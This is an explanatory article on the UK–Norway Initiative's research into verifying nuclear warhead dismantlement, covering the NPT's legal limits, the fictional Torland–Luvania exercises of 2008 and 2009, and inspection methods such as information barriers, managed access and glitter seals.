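# The UK–Norway Initiative on verifying nuclear warhead dismantlement

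## Why a state without nuclear weapons would check another state's warheads

The UK–Norway Initiative was a research collaboration on verifying nuclear disarmament. It began in 2007 and examined how a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could satisfy itself that a country with them, such as the United Kingdom, had really taken one apart. Researchers from the two countries rehearsed inspections of a mock warhead and built a measuring instrument together, and later they studied how inspectors come to trust what a host shows them. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a joint report by the two countries to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), describes the work as the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to collaborate in this field.

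*The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* (Heireng and Enger, 2010), a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes how little an inspector may be allowed to see. The host will probably not let the inspector touch the warhead. It will withhold technical drawings, exact weights, the amount of plutonium or uranium inside and the proportions of its isotopes (the variants of an element that differ in atomic weight). Any paperwork it releases will be heavily censored, and a dishonest host could have forged it. A radiation detector could reveal what the host wants to keep secret. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the casing and explosives around it absorb them in characteristic ways, so anyone with a complete reading could estimate the make-up, shape and weight of the material.

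Persbo, a verification researcher in London, and Bjørningstad, an adviser at the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, concluded that inspectors cannot verify a warhead with certainty (Persbo and Bjørningstad 2008). Inspectors may be able to spot a fake with fairly high confidence, but to prove that a weapon is genuine they would have to open it and compare it with a guide to its design, which no host will allow. The parties therefore have to accept some doubt, and the research question is how far they can reduce it.

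Nuclear-weapon states could inspect only each other, as the United States and Russia have done under their arms treaties. Heireng and Enger concede that this lowers the risk of secrets reaching the wrong hands, but they object that the roughly 185 states that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons would then have to take the word of the countries that own the arsenals. An inspector from one of those states is not necessarily neutral, though. Norway belongs to NATO and is covered by the American nuclear guarantee, and Heireng and Enger wonder how Russia or China could be sure of a British dismantlement that a close British ally had checked.

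### What the treaty forbids, and to whom

The NPT, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". They also may not in any way assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire one. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive such weapons or control over them, make or otherwise acquire them, or "seek or receive any assistance" in making them.

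The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance covers warhead design information, but only when the recipient is a state without nuclear weapons. If a British engineer lets a Norwegian inspector see how the core of a warhead is arranged, Britain may have breached Article I and Norway Article II. Article II also bans seeking assistance, so a Norwegian inspector who pressed for a better look could be at fault before learning anything. Norway therefore had its own legal reason not to see too much. The ban does not apply if the inspector is American. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) notes that Britain and the United States exchange sensitive nuclear materials, technology and information under a 1958 agreement.

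Between two nuclear-weapon states, the remaining worry is mainly national security, which is serious because few governments would reveal their capabilities to anyone but their closest allies. But a government can relax its own security rules. Heireng and Enger suggest that a nuclear-armed NATO member might do so for Norway, though the NPT's limits would still apply.

Those limits are less clear than the text suggests. Persbo and Bjørningstad asked whether a state "assists" another if it leaks something by accident, and whether information about a warhead's non-nuclear parts would count. They thought that on the strictest reading, the risk of admitting inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states would probably be too great, but that a more flexible reading could permit such inspections if both sides took the utmost care. Britain and Norway went ahead without settling the question. According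 to Plant, both countries came under scrutiny over whether their collaboration might pass on information that would help a state make a nuclear weapon, and this concern affected everything they did.

Article VI, by contrast, obliges every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The parties must also negotiate a treaty on general disarmament, covering weapons of every kind, "under strict and effective international control". Heireng and Enger infer that non-nuclear-weapon states have a duty to take part in disarmament, and that checks by the nuclear-weapon states alone fall short of the article's wording. Their first inference is safer than their second. Article VI does give every party a duty, but only to negotiate. It doesn't mention inspectors, and the phrase about international control applies to the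 treaty on general disarmament, which has not been concluded. Norway could reasonably cite the article when asking for a role, but could hardly claim a right to inspect.

### What happens to a warhead

Most modern warheads contain a hollow or solid core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, called the pit, inside a shell of high explosive that compresses it. Most also have a second stage that produces fusion. The nuclear parts, the explosive and the other components needed for detonation make up the physics package, which sits inside an outer casing.

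Countries dismantle nuclear warheads in different ways, but *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 report by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes the steps they all share. The armed forces retire the weapon, separate it from its missile or aircraft, and put it in storage. It then travels to a disassembly plant and usually goes into storage again. Technicians open the casing and remove the physics package. They then separate the explosive from the pit and the second stage, which at the American plant happens in a specially built cell. The United States counts the warhead as dismantled at that point. The pit goes into a sealed container and then into storage. In the United States, the work takes five days to three weeks per weapon.

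This sequence is hard to inspect because the object keeps changing rooms, containers and shape, and the host will not let inspectors watch the most revealing steps. Each change is a chance to swap something. Inspectors therefore try to maintain a chain of custody, which is unbroken evidence that nobody has swapped, opened or diverted an object between two points in time. They use seals, cameras and radiation detectors at doorways to do this.

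A perfect chain of custody shows only that what came out of the dismantlement process is what went in. Inspectors must also establish that a real warhead went in, which specialists call the initialization problem. Heireng and Enger propose a less demanding test. They argue that if the host removes enough weapons-grade material for one weapon from its stocks, it can build one fewer weapon, whatever the object was. This makes the inspector's task easier, but a host with plutonium to spare could surrender some of it and keep the warhead.

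Two further methods are meant to let inspectors work close to secrets without learning them. Under managed access, the host lets people without security clearance into a sensitive site under agreed rules, which may include escorts and covers over certain objects. An information barrier uses equipment and procedures to take a full measurement of a secret object but release only an agreed, unclassified answer, such as pass or fail.

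### Britain measures its own warheads, 1998 to 2005

In its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, Britain's new Labour government kept the country's nuclear weapons, reduced the number of warheads, and promised to develop ways to verify reductions. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the British nuclear weapons laboratory, spent 18 months on a first study and published it in April 2000. A month later, at the conference that NPT members hold every five years to review the treaty, Britain announced a research programme. Its diplomats pointed out that no multilateral system covered the dismantling of warheads, although arrangements existed for detecting nuclear tests and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear activities of non-nuclear-weapon states.

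The programme set out to study how to confirm that a declared warhead is genuine, how to follow its dismantlement, what happens to the nuclear material, and how to monitor the sites where a state makes its weapons. The researchers dropped the work on nuclear material because existing inspection systems dealt with it.

AWE could study how to confirm that a warhead is genuine by measuring real ones, which academics could not do. It took readings from two retired types, the WE177 bomb and the Chevaline missile warhead, and from the Trident warhead then in service. Fairly simple instruments could detect the nuclear material from outside, though often only from within a few metres. More precise ones could sometimes estimate its mass and part of its arrangement. British researchers then tried to deduce the design from such data. *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2005), the final report of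 the UK programme, firmly concluded from the results that some of these methods would need an information barrier under any future treaty.

Britain also tested managed access in May 2002, with a mock inspection in the area where AWE assembles and dismantles warheads. It wanted to find out whether the area could receive foreign inspectors who lacked security clearance. The exercise considerably affected operations and had consequences for security, but the government still concluded that some form of access was possible. It did not settle how much.

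The final report sorts evidence into identifiers, which establish what a thing is, and corroborators, which only support the claim. On a coffee jar, the label is an identifier and the unbroken foil seal is a corroborator. The report illustrates the difficulty with a workshop that machines weapon components. Cameras over the lathes might reveal too much, so the inspectors have to settle for two corroborators, records and remote readings of the lathes' electricity use. The two sides in the example agree on no identifier for the most sensitive step in the building.

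Security-cleared staff had made all the warhead measurements in classified surroundings, and Cliff and colleagues caution that the findings would not apply directly to a treaty with foreign inspectors. Britain had worked with the United States on the subject since 2000, without saying so in public, but Americans could lawfully see what Norwegians could not. The obvious next step was to find a partner without nuclear weapons. The written report ended with only a brief remark that Britain would explore "the possibility of some collaboration". At the 2005 review conference, the government went further and told other states that it was interested in working with them.

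### Two governments with reasons to try

The conference's members failed to agree on a final document, and many of them believed that the nuclear-weapon states had lost interest in their side of the bargain. Des Browne, who became British Defence Secretary in May 2006, recalls in a preface to Cliff and colleagues' report that he and the Foreign Secretary, Margaret Beckett, wanted to revive the consensus behind the treaty, and that this required the nuclear-weapon states to be seen to act on disarmament.

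Britain's governing Labour Party had also long been divided over nuclear weapons, and had badly lost an election in the 1980s on a promise to give them up. In March 2007 the government asked Parliament to approve keeping them, extending the life of the Trident missiles and starting concept work on new submarines. The motion passed by a majority of 248, thanks to votes from the Conservative opposition, while more than a quarter of Labour's own members voted against it. In the same month, about 20 people from British and Norwegian institutes met in London to discuss joint research on verification.

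Plant argues that the research helped Labour's leaders answer sceptics in their own party, because ministers could point to practical work on disarmament while they renewed the arsenal. Plant also calls this explanation rather cynical and incomplete, because the ministers in charge seem to have wished that Britain could do more but to have judged the risk too great. The dates are consistent with a mixed motive, since the research began in 1998, when the party was already uneasy about the weapons, but nine years before the vote on renewal, which therefore cannot have caused it.

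Norway's motive was simpler. Its governments had specialised in disarmament and played leading parts in the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. After the failed conference of 2005, Norway brought together an informal group of seven countries, including Britain, to rebuild agreement on nuclear disarmament. Heireng and Enger trace the joint work on warheads to this group, and acknowledge that such work also helps Norway's reputation as a serious actor. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for Norway's share of the work. In 2010 the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued on principle that "we cannot leave it to the nuclear weapon states alone" to decide when to do away with their weapons.

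In 2006 Norway set up a study group of experts from several of its research institutes, which began by examining Britain's work. One of the group's two discussion papers dealt with information barriers. In the other, Andreas Persbo and Morten Bremer-Maerli reviewed the British reports to the NPT conferences. They found the reports valuable and timely, but also fragmented and driven in part by "a technological opportunism". They thought Britain had tended to ask which methods were readily available, when it should first have asked what inspectors would need.

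The British final report supports them to a fair extent. It covers satellite pictures, pollution damage in plants, gold foil that neutrons make radioactive, and cameras that flag unusual behaviour (which the programme had not worked on), but it never ranks these techniques by how much an inspector would need them. Its last paragraph calls for a more focused approach to specific problems, so the British researchers had evidently also noticed the lack of focus.

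Persbo and Bremer-Maerli also criticized the British papers for discussing personnel only as a matter of clearance and security risk. The reviewers wanted research on how inspectors misuse instruments or lose sight of their purpose, and on the trust that can grow between teams who work together. They expected states to accept simple, familiar devices more readily than complex, new ones, and to prefer passive measurement, which records the radiation an object gives off by itself, to methods that fire radiation at it. They also thought inspectors should be free to take a device apart completely to see how it works.

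### Who took part

The first contacts, late in 2006, were between the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the British Ministry of Defence and the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a non-governmental organisation in London. Early in 2007, AWE joined on the British side, and three institutions joined on the Norwegian side: the Institute for Energy Technology, which has a research reactor and runs the national repository for low- and medium-level radioactive waste; the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment; and NORSAR, whose seismic stations monitor nuclear tests and had detected North Korea's first one in 2006. Norway had no direct experience of nuclear weapons disarmament. The participants agreed that an unclassified exchange was feasible and chose information barriers and managed access as its subjects.

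VERTIC, which belonged to neither government, helped to bring the two sides together and then served as an independent observer. Its report is one of the main accounts of the early exercises. But VERTIC's independence had limits. Persbo, who wrote the report with two others, had reviewed the British papers for the Norwegian study group. VERTIC's funders included both foreign ministries and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, although an American foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, paid for the report itself. These ties are no reason to distrust VERTIC's description of events, but its favourable verdict on the Initiative is less independent because it had helped to start it.

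## The December 2008 exercise: negotiating access to a mock weapons laboratory

In December 2008 a British team travelled to Norway to play inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Their Norwegian hosts played officials of a country that had decided to dismantle ten atomic bombs. The two sides rehearsed the stage before an inspection. The visitors toured the buildings where the hosts would later take a bomb apart, and the teams negotiated what the inspectors would be able to do there. They put the agreement into practice in June 2009.

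A joint planning team had been preparing since 2007, with VERTIC as observer. The planners chose to follow a single warhead from a larger arsenal because, as Heireng and Enger explain, that is the simplest case to check. Establishing a country's total number of warheads would be much harder. The planners also left out cheating, although the hosts had practised evasion in an American exercise of the 1960s described by Cliff and colleagues. The Norwegian exercises could therefore show whether two countries can agree on checks and carry them out, but not whether the checks would catch a deceptive host. Britain mainly wanted states without nuclear weapons to understand how complicated dismantlement is, and regarded workable inspection procedures as a bonus rather than critical.

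### Keeping real secrets out of the game

Norway and the United Kingdom kept checking the work against the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons. In their 2010 report, they list four precautions: they swapped roles, held the exercises in Norway, used a cobalt source instead of plutonium, and invented the weapons laboratory. All four made the exercise safer but also less realistic.

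The role swap had the largest effect. British weapons specialists know what is secret about a warhead. If they had played the hosts, their choices about which questions to refuse and which objects to cover might have revealed something about real weapons to the Norwegians. The Norwegian hosts had no such secrets to reveal. Heireng and Enger call the swap an extra layer of protection against unintended leaks, and say it also forced each side to understand how the other thinks.

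The drawback of swapping roles was that the Norwegian hosts did not know what a real host would hide. According to Cliff and colleagues, they protected whatever they judged most worth protecting, since they could not know which details of a dismantlement line are critical. Their refusals reflect the guesses of careful outsiders, and are weak evidence of what Britain would refuse, let alone Russia or China. The British players could comment when a refusal seemed realistic, and did so at least once, but they could hardly correct the hosts in detail. Telling a Norwegian that an uncovered object should have been under a sheet would have revealed the kind of information the swap was meant to protect. The British inspectors were not typical either, because they came from a country that builds warheads. A team from a state like Norway would have started with much less idea of what to ask.

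Holding the exercises in Norway meant that no Norwegian had to enter a British weapons plant, where even traces of contamination can reveal the composition of the material handled there. *Verifikasjon av kjernevåpennedrusting* (2009), a note by the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority (Statens strålevern), describes how the hosts used existing buildings of the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment at Kjeller, near Oslo. The tour also included Norway's repository for radioactive waste. None of these was a high-security site, and the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access* (2012) acknowledges that the players could simulate security measures only to a limited extent and that the safety rules did not quite match those of a real weapons complex.

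The mock bomb held cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope, where a real one would have had plutonium. Anyone may discuss radiation readings from cobalt, and the UK Ministry of Defence explained in its March 2010 summary, *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, that the surrogate allowed the participants to talk freely about all the technical problems. Cobalt-60 was also much simpler to look for, because it emits gamma rays but no neutrons, while plutonium emits both. Detecting cobalt also did not test whether an instrument could establish that plutonium is of the isotopic quality weapons need, or that there is enough of it for a bomb.

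The planners assembled the laboratory from simple elements that any weapons complex might contain, such as an explosives store, a dismantlement area and a long-term store for nuclear material. They did not model it on a British site because a faithful copy could have revealed how a working plant handles and guards its warheads. The sequence of dismantlement steps followed real practice, but the Norwegians altered it to imitate secrecy and make it less predictable.

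Before the exercise, Persbo and Bjørningstad had pointed out that inspectors at an operating plant would interrupt its work and come close to activities unrelated to their task. According to Cliff and colleagues, this was not a major issue at the mock site at Kjeller, because everyone followed a strict timetable that the planners had drawn up.

### Torland, Luvania and the Odin bomb

The Norwegians played the Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, and the British played the Republic of Luvania, a non-nuclear-weapon state. To make the two countries believable, the planners gave them histories, economies and security worries. They described Torland's whole arsenal, wrote a timeline of its nuclear tests, and produced fictional public sources that both teams could consult beforehand.

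Torland's arsenal included the Odin, an air-dropped bomb. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten 2011), a talk by a Norwegian defence scientist, gives its fictional yield as 30 kilotons, roughly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. Torland declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining Odins and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. The treaty-accountable item, the object Torland had to account for, was the bomb's pit. Dismantlement would be complete once the pit was in a monitored store.

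Torland's declaration described the Odin only as "a plutonium-based atomic bomb". The inspectors could check only what the host had declared, and this description gave them no mass or isotopic ratio to test.

Several layers of agreement governed the inspection. The top layer was the real Non-Proliferation Treaty. Below it was a fictional treaty between the two countries, the Portland Pact, whose text the planners never wrote. They did write a Verification Procedure, which set out both sides' rights, the conduct expected of them and the scope of the inspections. It provided for two visits, one to get to know the site and negotiate, and one to monitor the dismantlement. It also encouraged Torland to take extra, voluntary steps to build trust. The players themselves had to write the most detailed layer, the Framework Monitoring Agreement, a plan that briefly described the dismantlement and listed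 what the inspectors would do.

The arrangement was one-sided because Luvania had no warheads to show in return. Torland could gain nothing from the visit except others' belief in its declaration.

### What the two sides wanted

The Norwegians held a dry run in November 2008 with staff from several laboratories, and the British attended to test the scenario. Significant work remained afterwards, and Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) judged the dry run indispensable in *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*. In December the players were in role from the moment they left the inspectors' hotel. Torland provided the transport, trained the visitors in its access rules and gave presentations. After a round of negotiation, the inspectors toured the site and the talks then resumed.

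The British had held several preparatory meetings at home to understand how the dismantlement worked, find weak points in the chain of custody, and propose seals, inspections or measurements to strengthen them. They pressed the Norwegian hosts from the outset. They said that Luvania would accept only a plan that could withstand international scrutiny, and that the whole undertaking depended on how far Torland would cooperate. The British felt strongly that an inspecting country's reputation would suffer badly if it later emerged that the host had deceived its inspectors. They also reminded the hosts that Torland had invited them. This put the Norwegians at a slight disadvantage in December, although by June the pressure had shifted to the inspectors.

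The Norwegians were more reserved. They tried to find out what the British wanted, used their presentations to answer questions, and referred some matters to a higher authority. They gave as few details as they could, and generally granted requests only when they raised no national security or proliferation concerns. The two sides haggled over floor plans, photographs, serial numbers, who would place the seals and who would break them, and even the surfaces the seals would stick to.

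### The request to see the bomb

The most instructive dispute was over where to use the information barrier, the pass-or-fail instrument. The inspectors asked to use it on the Odin bomb outside any container, because a reading taken through a closed container can show that something inside emits the expected radiation, but the source could be another object that the host has put there. A reading on the bomb itself would show that the radiation came from it and strengthen the chain of custody.

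The Norwegians refused because they suspected a ploy, and they were partly right. The inspectors admitted that they had also wanted more time to look at the weapon's shape and outer casing. Statens strålevern warns that the outer shape of a warhead may be classified, so in a real plant the British might have been seeking secret information.

The British players thought that a real host would judge such requests case by case but would probably have refused this one, even though their technical argument was sound. An honest inspector and a spy could have made the same request for the same stated reason, and the hosts could not grant the useful part without the rest. Persbo and Bjørningstad had also foreseen the opposite risk. They expected hosts to offer minimal openness to be safe, and warned that inspectors might then conclude that the host was hiding something. The refusal left a gap in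 the inspectors' evidence that they would have had reason to find suspicious.

### Provisional promises and safety rules

The Norwegians tended to describe their concessions as "agreements in principle". Cliff and colleagues regard this as a negotiating tactic that gave Torland a way out if the two sides later disagreed. Norway and the United Kingdom give a security reason, suggesting that a host might agree only in principle until it has collected all the requests. Facts that are harmless individually can become sensitive in combination, and a host that answers each question as it comes may not notice this. For example, the outer dimensions of a container and the thickness of its padding would together reveal the maximum size of the object inside.

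The hosts had reason for this caution, since one of the aims the British team leader had set was to "stitch together information". But evasive hosts would have used the same words, and a provisional yes was of little use to the inspectors until the hosts confirmed it.

Safety rules raised a similar difficulty. National law may restrict what anyone can do near explosives and radioactive material. These rules decided some of the hosts' answers, and Høibråten reports that they often limited the inspectors more than anything else. The participants recognised that a cynical host could exploit them to keep inspectors away from sensitive areas. Persbo and Bjørningstad had recommended explaining such restrictions to inspectors at the start, including the limits on clothing and equipment, so that nobody would mistake a precaution for obstruction. To detect a dishonest host, inspectors would also need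 some way to check that the rule exists and applies to the room in question.

The inspectors were also wary of concessions, because they knew a host might give way on small points to draw attention away from larger ones. But a host also has an innocent reason to cooperate, since a smooth inspection ends sooner and disrupts the plant less.

### What they agreed

By the end of the visit, the teams had agreed on the outline of a monitoring plan. The chain of custody would begin when the bomb entered the dismantlement facility and end when the pit reached monitored storage. Inspectors would track the bomb and its parts whenever these moved within or between buildings. They could not watch the two most sensitive operations, removing the physics package from the casing and disassembling the package, so the teams spent much of the negotiation on how to maintain the chain of custody during those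 steps.

The British insisted on two checks at every point, so that if one failed, through accident or tampering, the other would allow the inspectors to investigate and recover. For example, if the seal on a door broke, footage from a camera trained on the door could show whether anyone had gone through. This principle also made refusals easier for the inspectors to accept, because they did not depend on a single measurement that the host might deny them.

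In return, the inspectors accepted strict rules. Torland would cancel the visit if any inspector failed to hand over a forbidden item, and an inspector who left part of the visit could not rejoin that part. The inspectors could write only in numbered notepads that Torland supplied and checked. However, they obtained a private room where they could work and store things without interference from Torland's staff.

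Equipment was harder to settle. Each side would have to show the other its devices and information well before using them. In a real inspection, this would involve proving that an instrument was accurate and had no hidden functions, but the players only pretended to do these checks because real ones were too difficult. The plan also relied on an unfinished instrument, the information barrier. Reistad and colleagues say that it was instrumental in reaching the December agreement, but the two countries were still building the prototypes in May 2009, so the negotiators had agreed on what the device should do before they knew whether it would work.

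A small group from both teams then drafted the Framework Monitoring Agreement and circulated it to the other players for comment. In the game, the governments of Torland and Luvania would approve it.

### The gaps in the text

Reistad and colleagues, who were among the organisers, told NPT members in May 2009 that the exercise had met all of the British and Norwegian aims and far exceeded the planners' expectations. But they also said that the teams had accepted the monitoring plan only "in principle", and that even at this basic level the details were the difficult part. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, a NORSAR report, likewise describes the result as a broad agreement.

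Many details still needed negotiation before monitoring could start, although both teams had thought most issues were settled when the visit ended. Several parts of the agreement were too vague to act on, and the June exercise was too close to allow another round of play. The planners therefore met outside the game to review and amend the text. They asked the British players what information was missing and sent back answers as minutes from an imaginary workshop.

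The planners communicated poorly with the players about these minutes, and the players did not realise how important the minutes were until the June exercise began. Many of the British admitted they had not read them. Some of the Norwegians said it was hard to absorb a document they had not helped to write.

The short timetable explains part of this. The participants noted that a real negotiation would take longer, and that a real treaty would have no planners to step in and complete it. But the timetable does not explain why both teams believed they had nearly finished. Even with experienced negotiators, a willing host and only one bomb to follow, they overlooked points that they noticed only when they reread the text. "Unclear language leads to uncertainty, no exceptions," said Persbo, speaking for VERTIC in the 2009 presentation.

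The minutes supplied the missing answers, but the people who had to apply them had not argued over them and so did not know them well. More precise wording would not have solved this problem. Cliff and colleagues recommend a second round of negotiation inside the game, but caution that the talks must not go on so long that the monitoring never begins. The British players also said that another visit before the monitoring would have been useful.

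In 2015, after a further exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors would probably need several visits to a site, and that significant discussions should take place well before the first. They also concluded that only agreed and unambiguous procedures can reduce the risk that one side will change its behaviour. The Norwegian hosts' habit of agreeing to requests in principle fits poorly with that advice. It is defensible while requests are still coming in, but a host would have to give a firm answer to every request it had provisionally accepted before the inspectors returned to monitor the dismantlement.

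## The June 2009 exercise: following a mock warhead through dismantlement

The British inspectors returned to Kjeller in June 2009 to follow the Odin bomb through dismantlement, which took several days. According to Høibråten, the bomb went from a temporary store to an area where technicians removed the physics package from the casing. At the next stop they separated the pit from the explosive, and the pit then went to a monitored store at a nuclear waste facility.

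Every morning the two teams met in the inspectors' private room, in a low-security part of the site, to go through the day's work. The hosts then led the inspectors through a checkpoint into the high-security area. At agreed points the hosts presented a sealed container that they said held the bomb or its pit, using a different container at each stage. The item stayed in a secure interim store overnight.

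The hosts kept the most revealing steps out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors had to infer what happened in a closed room from what they knew about the room beforehand and from everything that went in and came out. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) includes photographs of two of the hidden steps. One shows technicians lifting the bomb out of its transport container, and the other shows the pit inside the bomb after they removed a hatch.

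### Clearing the rooms and guarding the doors

Before the technicians started work, the inspectors checked the empty rooms with two hand-held radiation monitors, one for gamma rays and one for neutrons. Heireng and Enger explain that the inspectors had to be sure the information barrier was detecting something inside the supposed weapon, not a source hidden elsewhere in the room. Using both monitors made a source harder to hide, because a host would need a bulky shield to block both kinds of radiation. Lead stops gamma rays much better than it stops neutrons, while water and plastic do the opposite. The neutron check was only practice in this exercise, because the mock bomb contained cobalt, which was not a neutron source.

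The inspectors then took control of the boundary. The teams had reduced the entrances to the minimum the work required, and the inspectors checked every person, tool and container that crossed in either direction. The only exceptions were the sealed containers that Torland said held the bomb or its parts. The inspectors tested these separately. After the dismantlement, the inspectors swept the rooms again in case the hosts had left any of the material behind. Cliff and colleagues thought this boundary control was particularly useful for the steps that inspectors could not watch.

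Sweeping was very slow, and its value depended on the building. Norway and the United Kingdom prefer buildings that inspectors can walk around, because one under a thick mound of earth could conceal a cavity. At a working weapons plant, unlike at Kjeller, earlier warheads may have left contamination, and an inspector looking for hidden sources could pick up readings the host must keep secret.

Heireng and Enger therefore suggest a new building reserved for monitored dismantlement. It would have no old contamination, and inspectors could watch its construction to make sure it had no hidden rooms. The twelve non-nuclear-weapon states that Britain and Norway invited to a workshop in December 2011 were less enthusiastic. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's workshop report, the participants expected the cost to be prohibitive and noted that a dedicated building would not remove the restrictions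 imposed by national security and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Glitter seals

As soon as the inspectors had swept a room, they put seals inside it. They also sealed the containers that held the bomb or its parts. The seals identified each container and would show whether anyone had opened one or taken material out of a room during the work.

The hosts supplied commercial seals that show signs of tampering. They could have kept spares, which would have let them break a seal, remove what they wanted and put an identical seal in its place. To prevent this, the inspectors brought glitter and, in their private room, fixed a little to each seal with clear adhesive shortly before using it. The flakes settled at random, so each seal had a pattern that the hosts could not plan and would find very hard to copy. Specialists call this random particulate identification.

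The inspectors photographed the glitter when they applied a seal and again when they came back to check it. They compared the two pictures in their own room, with their own software, using blink comparison. The computer alternates the pictures in the same position on the screen. If the pattern is unchanged, the image appears still, but a flake that has moved or disappeared seems to flicker, which people notice easily.

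Norway and the United Kingdom judged the comparison very effective, but the participants disagreed about whether an inspection should rely on human eyesight at all. The two countries suggested automating the comparison. The host also supplied all the equipment used inside the high-security area, so the inspectors' trusted software was comparing pictures from equipment they had not checked. If a host altered a camera to return an old image, the glitter would offer no protection.

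Surveillance cameras, which were imaginary in the exercise, were meant to back up the seals. They would watch places where the hosts had nothing to hide, such as ceilings and the exits that both sides had agreed to leave unused.

### Testing every container

The inspection began with the container that, according to Torland, held the complete bomb. The information barrier tested it for the agreed gamma-ray signature and gave a pass. After each stage of dismantlement, the teams used the instrument again on the container that was supposed to hold the pit. All four tests in the exercise gave a pass. At the last stage the pit was in a blue barrel, and the teams tested it with both prototypes the two countries had built.

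All the other containers had to be free of radioactive material. The inspectors checked them with ordinary detectors, which show their readings openly. A host can allow this because a container with nothing radioactive inside gives off no secret signal. Once the inspectors had confirmed that a container held no radioactive material, it could leave the building.

These negative tests closed a gap in the positive ones. The barrier checked that the declared material was present but did not measure its mass, so a dishonest host might have removed part of the core and still passed with the rest. The ordinary detectors should have found the removed part if it left in another container, and the final sweep should have found it if it stayed in the room. The inspectors then sealed the pit's container for its journey to the monitored store.

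The inspectors also gathered some evidence about the bomb itself. Before the dismantlement, the hosts let a few of them see the outer casing, although in December the hosts had refused to allow an information barrier test on the uncovered bomb. The inspectors could measure some dimensions and check these and the serial numbers against documents from Torland. They also took photographs to show that they had carried out the agreed checks.

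### What the hosts controlled

Torland's staff surrounded all this work with rules, most of them intended to stop a visitor from carrying information out.

| The hosts' control | What it protected |
|---|---|
| A short CV from each inspector in advance, and identity checks at the entrance to the high-security area | Kept out people whom the hosts had not vetted |
| Security and safety briefings | Reduced accidental breaches of the rules, and injuries |
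| Surrender of phones and watches, a change of clothes and a search with a metal detector | Kept out hidden cameras, recorders and sensors |
| Escorts and guards | Kept inspectors to the agreed places and activities |
| Covers over objects, and marked zones that inspectors could not enter | Hid tools and shapes that could reveal something about the design |
| Instruments supplied by the hosts and operated by their staff | Prevented measurements outside the agreement |
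| Joint custody of measurement data until Torland released it | Gave the hosts time to look for secrets in the results |
| Numbered notepads and pens, which the hosts collected and checked | Kept sensitive observations out of the inspectors' notes |

The players only pretended to carry out some of these measures, including the background checks and the change of clothes. Cliff and colleagues note that new clothes and a search also address a danger American researchers warned of in the 1960s, that an inspector could collect tiny samples of material without an escort noticing. The Norwegian hosts banned paper tissues for this reason, although several inspectors had severe colds.

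The controls also complicated the inspectors' work, because the hosts had to approve everything that passed between the high-security area and the inspectors' private room. Norway and the United Kingdom expect a real host to let through handwritten notes and photographs of seals, but probably not computers or complex data files. An inspection plan that depends on analysing raw data in private would therefore fail.

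The hosts disagreed among themselves about how to apply the rules. Their general policy was to grant access unless they could find a security or proliferation reason to refuse. Torland's head of security often objected bitterly, and wanted the British to justify each request instead. The two teams also had heated arguments, and the Norwegians accused the British of asking for more access just to see how far they could go. As these requests went further beyond the agreed scope, the hosts became firmer.

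Cliff and colleagues recommend that hosts explain their refusals, because inspectors will judge a covered object by the explanation that comes with it. Norway and the United Kingdom point out that a host cannot always give one. A full account of why a shape is secret may disclose the secret. The teams can reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance what the hosts will cover, but an inspector who meets an unexpected cover will still have to take some of the host's reasons on trust.

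### What went wrong

The hosts had too few people. They expected the facility staff to help with the inspection and escort the inspectors at the same time, and some staff were unsure which job was theirs. At times the inspectors outnumbered the staff, and some inspectors were able to take measurements with nobody watching.

Under the agreement, Torland's staff were to take every measurement and apply every seal while the inspectors supervised. According to Cliff and colleagues, misunderstandings led the hosts to let the inspectors take all the measurements. "All" is probably too strong, because one of NORSAR's photographs shows a host operating the information barrier while an inspector looks on. But in each account, the hosts lost control of at least some measurements. With a real warhead this would have been serious, since an ordinary detector held against the wrong container could have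 given an inspector the data that the information barrier is meant to hide.

Norway and the United Kingdom suggest assigning some escorts to a particular room, object or instrument, so that those escorts need to know only the rules for that part of the work. This would probably take more staff. Where safety rules limit the number of people in a room, every extra escort leaves less space for inspectors and slows the inspection.

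Some seals began to peel off the painted walls, and a seal that falls off is hard to distinguish from one that somebody has removed. Tags in awkward corners were difficult to photograph. Applying and checking so many seals took a long time, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. The two countries thought the seals might be adequate for a few days, but warned that over a longer period a host with a state's resources could get around them. Cliff and colleagues propose research on enclosures that show signs of tampering, such as a protective box around a whole container, which could replace some of the seals.

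Covered tools were a more fundamental problem. The technicians needed some of them for the dismantlement, so the inspectors could not seal them up, and the hosts would not let anyone look under the covers. The covers protected the hosts' secrets, but they could also hide a shielded radioactive source to imitate the bomb, or a shielded box for removing the real core, inside the area that the inspectors had just cleared. Norway and the United Kingdom offer no solution and say only that the issue needs more thought.

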